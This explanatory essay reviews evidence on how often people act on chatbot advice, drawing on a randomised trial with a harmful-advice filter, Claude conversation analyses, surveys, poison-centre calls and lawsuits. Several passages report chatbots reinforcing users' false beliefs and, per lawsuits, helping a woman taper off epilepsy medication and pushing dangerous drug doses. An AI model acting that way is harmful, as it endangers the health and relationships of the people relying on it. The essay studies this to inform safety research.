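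Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody in the hobby group followed any advice, and the 59.5% who said they had were all mistaken or being polite. If people who ignored advice about personal problems were just as likely to say they had followed it, the true rate among those given such advice would be about 40%. The true rate is probably between 40% and 75.6%, but the trial can't narrow the range because it has no independent record of what anyone did.

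Some people may also have been inclined to give positive answers. Those who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements in well-being, and this link was at least as strong for advice about hobbies as for advice about personal problems. Taking up any suggestion may be good for people, or, as Luettgau and colleagues suggest, those who like to report following advice may also like to report feeling better. Overall, discussing a personal problem did no more for people's well-being after two to three weeks than chatting about a hobby.

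False reports matter less when researchers compare two randomly assigned versions of a chatbot, since both groups answer the same question and are probably about equally likely to exaggerate. When the chatbot had participants' personal details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. This is reasonable evidence that personalised advice is more persuasive, although the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. Telling the chatbot to emphasise safety or to be more concrete made no clear difference to how many people said they followed its advice.

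### Intentions and high stakes

Right after the conversation, participants also rated how much they intended to follow the advice. Of all their ratings, this one best predicted whether they reported following it weeks later. Its coefficient was 0.66, compared with 0.13 for how surprising they found the advice. If these come from a logistic model, as seems likely for a yes-or-no outcome, each unit of intention multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.9.

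That is a clear link, but it doesn't give the share of people with a firm intention who acted on it, which researchers would need to correct vignette results. Both answers also came from the same person. Someone who tends to agree with researchers will say yes both times, and someone who remembers promising to follow the advice may not want to admit they forgot. The link between intention and real action could therefore be weaker than the link between the two answers.

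Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o read each conversation and rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice was. The most worrying result is that more than 60% of people reported following the advice even when these ratings were high. The researchers conclude that users don't adjust how much they rely on a chatbot according to the possible consequences.

This goes further than the evidence allows, because nobody randomly assigned the stakes. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people chose their own problems and steered the conversation. Someone who has wanted to leave their job for a year may ask about resigning, get encouragement and resign. Someone with a vague wish to sleep better may get a harmless tip and forget it. The first person followed high-stakes advice and the second ignored low-stakes advice because they differed in how much they already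 wanted to act. A person equally motivated to follow both kinds of advice might still be far more careful with the high-stakes advice.

People may still have been somewhat more cautious when the stakes were higher. The best estimate was that they followed advice slightly less often as the stakes rose, but the 95% interval only just included no change. Few conversations reached the highest level of stakes, and most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems.

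"High stakes" also didn't mean dangerous in this trial. Advice to change careers or end a relationship can be consequential but sound, and the researchers had tried to remove unsound advice before anyone saw it.

### The filter and what it hides

To build their filter, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, careers coaches and family counsellors write standards for judging advice and use them to grade about 6,700 examples, from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Two experts graded each example, and a third stepped in when their grades were more than a point apart. The experts often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the topic, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples, which left 6,274.

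They used these to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model made by Meta, to recognise harmful advice. On examples it had not seen, it gave the right grade 70% of the time. When it only had to separate safe advice (0 or 1) from clearly harmful advice (3 or 4), it was right 96% of the time, compared with 77% before the training and 93% for GPT-4o without this training. This second test was fairly easy because it left out the borderline grade of 2 and the examples the experts couldn't agree on.

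During the trial, the filter checked every reply before the participant saw it. If it flagged one, the chatbot wrote another. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (just under 1%) would have seen at least one such reply. The true number may be a little higher, because nobody counted harmful replies that the filter missed. Instructing the chatbot to emphasise safety didn't detectably reduce the number of harmful replies, so the filter was a better safeguard than the instruction.

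Because the filter worked, the trial contains no known case of a person deciding whether to follow harmful advice. The 75.6% rate is for advice that was mostly sensible, and people may have followed it partly for that reason, so we can't multiply 22 by 75.6% and conclude that about 17 people would have acted on harmful advice. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, people were much less willing to follow inaccurate replies than accurate ones. But people might follow a harmful reply as often as a good one if its danger is hard to see.

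Switching off the filter would have shown very little about how often people follow harmful advice. If 11 of the 22 people had followed it, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 31% to 69%. Researchers would need about 42,000 participants for 400 of them to receive a harmful reply, and they would have to let each of those replies through knowing they could have stopped it.

Researchers could still learn something safely from the 22 by showing each of them the blocked reply and a correction after the conversation, then asking whether they would have believed the reply and what they would have done. The answers would be hypothetical, and participants would already know the reply was wrong. But unlike in most vignettes, the questions would concern the participant's own problem and a mistake the model had really made.

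The trial also differs from ordinary use in ways unrelated to the filter. The researchers paid people to have one conversation, whereas people at home talk to a chatbot because they want an answer, and may come back every day for months. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single short session with the general public partly for safety, so their results are weak evidence about someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot all night.

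### Looking for signs of action in chat logs

Researchers can study people who turned to a chatbot on their own by looking at existing conversations. Users sometimes come back and tell the chatbot what they did. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025.

A language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated how far each remaining conversation might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Where the risk was at least moderate, it also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. A separate program grouped and summarised the results, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's private chats.

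In 0.048% of conversations, about 720, the model found signs that users had adopted a false view of reality, and in many cases had acted on it. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. In another 0.018%, about 270, users had done something that conflicted with their own values. They had typically sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it, writing comments such as "I regretted it instantly."

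Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so. Most of the users who had adopted a distorted belief also still held it, so they saw no reason to complain. If the bromide patient had bought the chemical and never returned to the chat, the transcript would not have shown that he acted on the advice.

But the count could also be too high. If a model wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, it would produce 300 false cases, more than the 270 cases of regretted actions. The raters generally agreed with humans about how serious a conversation was, but they made some mistakes. For instance, when looking for users who treated Claude as their master, they also flagged conversations in which users had Claude call *them* master. The cases also rely on users' own reports of what they did, such as "I sent it."

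The rates are also shares of all conversations, including the roughly 40% about software. To measure how often people follow dangerous advice, researchers would have to count the conversations in which Claude gave some and find out what happened after each. They can't learn what happened afterward from the logs alone. A company could learn more by contacting a random sample of users a few days after a risky answer, correcting it and asking what they had done in the meantime. It would need their permission, and it shouldn't wait a few days to correct an answer that might kill someone.

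User ratings don't work as a substitute for following up with users. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion than to others, so low ratings would be a poor way for a company to find its harmful advice.

### Surveys of what people did

Surveys can reach people who never went back to the chat. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other health professional. KFF didn't ask what the AI had recommended, so we can't tell whether the rest stayed at home on its advice. About a fifth of users said a major reason they used AI was that they couldn't afford a provider, so some may have been told to see a doctor and been unable to.

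Other surveys include direct questions about acting on the advice. Gallup found that 14% of Americans who had recently used AI for health advice had skipped a visit to a provider because of it. Hoodline's *Bay Area Data Doc Steps Into Spotlight as AI Chatbots Steer Millions* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults, about a quarter of whom were recent users, and puts the number who skipped a visit at 14 million. By those percentages, it should be closer to 9 million.

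The figures vary a lot between surveys. *Generative AI use before medical visits* surveyed people in Poland recruited through social media. Of the 519 who had consulted an AI before a medical visit, 27.7% had at some point skipped a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one. Another 17.5% couldn't remember or preferred not to answer, so the true share in this group could be as high as 45%. In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, 11.6% of 2,460 people had deferred or cancelled care because of AI advice, or about 19% of the 1,525 who had ever asked an AI about their health. A survey by eHealth, a company that sells health insurance online, asked a broader question and found a much higher rate. Almost two-thirds of users had acted on AI medical advice without consulting a doctor, according to Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions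 of most users*.

None of these percentages is a rate of following advice, because the surveys don't establish how many people received the advice. For example, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Saudi survey, found that 22.3% of people had postponed seeing a doctor because an AI reassured them, and 25.3% had sought care because an AI told them to. If an AI had reassured 80% of participants at some point, about 28% of those reassured put off a visit, but if it had reassured only 30%, about 74% did.

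The surveys also don't measure outcomes. Most people who skip a doctor's visit over a mild cold are fine, and the chatbot was right to reassure them. To count cases of dangerous advice, researchers would need to know what was wrong with each person, and the person may not know that either.

The result closest to dangerous advice comes from Poland, where 377 of the 880 people who had used AI for health had changed how they looked after themselves without asking a doctor first. Most had changed their diet or supplements or taken an over-the-counter medicine, but 56 (6.4% of the users) had stopped taking a medication. Some of them may have read an accurate list of side effects and decided for themselves, which would be less alarming than a chatbot telling them to stop. The risk also depends heavily on whether the medication was an antihistamine or an epilepsy drug.

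Asking users whether the advice was good doesn't help much either. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults, and only 5% of those who used chatbots for health found the information unhelpful. But someone whom a chatbot had just wrongly reassured about chest pain would probably call that helpful too.

### Poison centres, lawsuits and the missing denominator

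French poison centres have a record, which doesn't depend on memory, of people acting on AI advice. Google introduced AI summaries in its French search results on 23 July 2026. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026) reports that calls in July and August rose by 22% in Toulouse and 78% in Marseille, where the increase later reached 140%. In Paris they rose by up to 100% or more. People asked whether they could eat a yogurt a day past its date, or a salad that had had a slug in it. At least half of the Paris callers said they had consulted Google or a chatbot first. Some apologised for ringing about something so minor and said the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

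This is good evidence that many people do what an AI tells them. The calls are on record, the timing fits, and the callers give the AI as their reason for ringing. The figures also roughly match, because if calls have doubled, half of them are additional. But the centres can't calculate what share of people follow the advice, because they don't know how many saw the phone number and didn't ring.

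The advice was also cautious, and ringing a free helpline is easy. The same records would be a poor way to find people who followed dangerous advice. If an AI wrongly says that a mushroom is edible, the person eats it without calling anyone, and the centre hears about it only if they fall ill and someone makes the connection. (The cautious advice may still be doing harm. The Marseille centre has a single line, which hospital doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote.)

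Lawsuits start with a person who was hurt. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) lists several from this year. A man in Florida alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lung nearly killed him. The parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a third case, over a fatal overdose, in which the complaint claims that ChatGPT helped a user named Sam choose his next drug and pushed increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations.

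These cases can supply the wording of the advice, which the bromide report lacked. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). A conversation that long can show how an idea developed, who raised it first and whether the chatbot ever objected. Researchers should read a complaint with care, since lawyers choose the passages that help their client.

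The cause of Wan's death is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the claim that reducing the drug contributed to her death. People with epilepsy can also die suddenly while taking their medication. Even if stopping the drug killed her, a court or a researcher would have to ask whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT, and a single case has no control group for comparison.

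A handful of lawsuits also can't show how often people follow dangerous advice. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). If 1 in 100,000 of them got an answer that could kill, that would be 2,300 people a week. If 5% of those people followed it, 115 a week would be in danger, and if half did, 1,150 would. Three lawsuits in a year are compatible with either figure, because most people who follow bad advice escape harm, never connect their illness with the chatbot, or don't sue. Case reports and incident databases also lack a denominator, the number of people who received dangerous advice.

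### Replacing memory with records

Researchers could avoid relying on participants' memory by checking appointments, receipts, pharmacy records or sensors, such as pill bottles that log when someone opens them. Few chatbot studies do this. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* found that most evidence on behaviour came from reports by patients or their carers, without long-term objective checks.

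It does describe one trial that came closer. A chatbot encouraged vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, and the researchers counted verified or scheduled appointments. These were 3.85 times as common with the chatbot as with usual care, though a scheduled appointment doesn't guarantee a vaccination. But in another trial, a chatbot that promoted HIV-prevention drugs to young men led to fewer clinic bookings and less use of the drugs than recruitment through the men's own social networks.

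Both chatbots were specialised tools that gave advice doctors would endorse. Hutnyan (2026) says in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that we know "next to nothing" about how people use general chatbots for their own questions and what happens to those people.

Researchers could start by repeating the AI Security Institute's trial with advice that leaves a trace, such as booking an eye test or buying a particular kind of notebook, and asking a random third of participants for proof. If 75% said they had followed the advice but records confirmed it for only 50%, the gap would show how much people exaggerate. It would be wise not to mention the proof until the follow-up, because people who expect a check may follow the advice for that reason alone.

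The correction might not carry over to dangerous advice. People exaggerate how often they do things that make them look sensible, such as having their eyes tested, but they may well hide that they stopped a medicine because a chatbot told them to. With patients' consent, researchers could use pharmacy records to see who stopped collecting a prescription in the weeks after asking a chatbot about side effects, and compare them with similar patients who hadn't asked. People who ask about side effects are more likely to have them, so some would have stopped anyway. But a pharmacist could ring everyone who missed a refill and ask why they stopped, which would protect the patients as well as inform the researchers.
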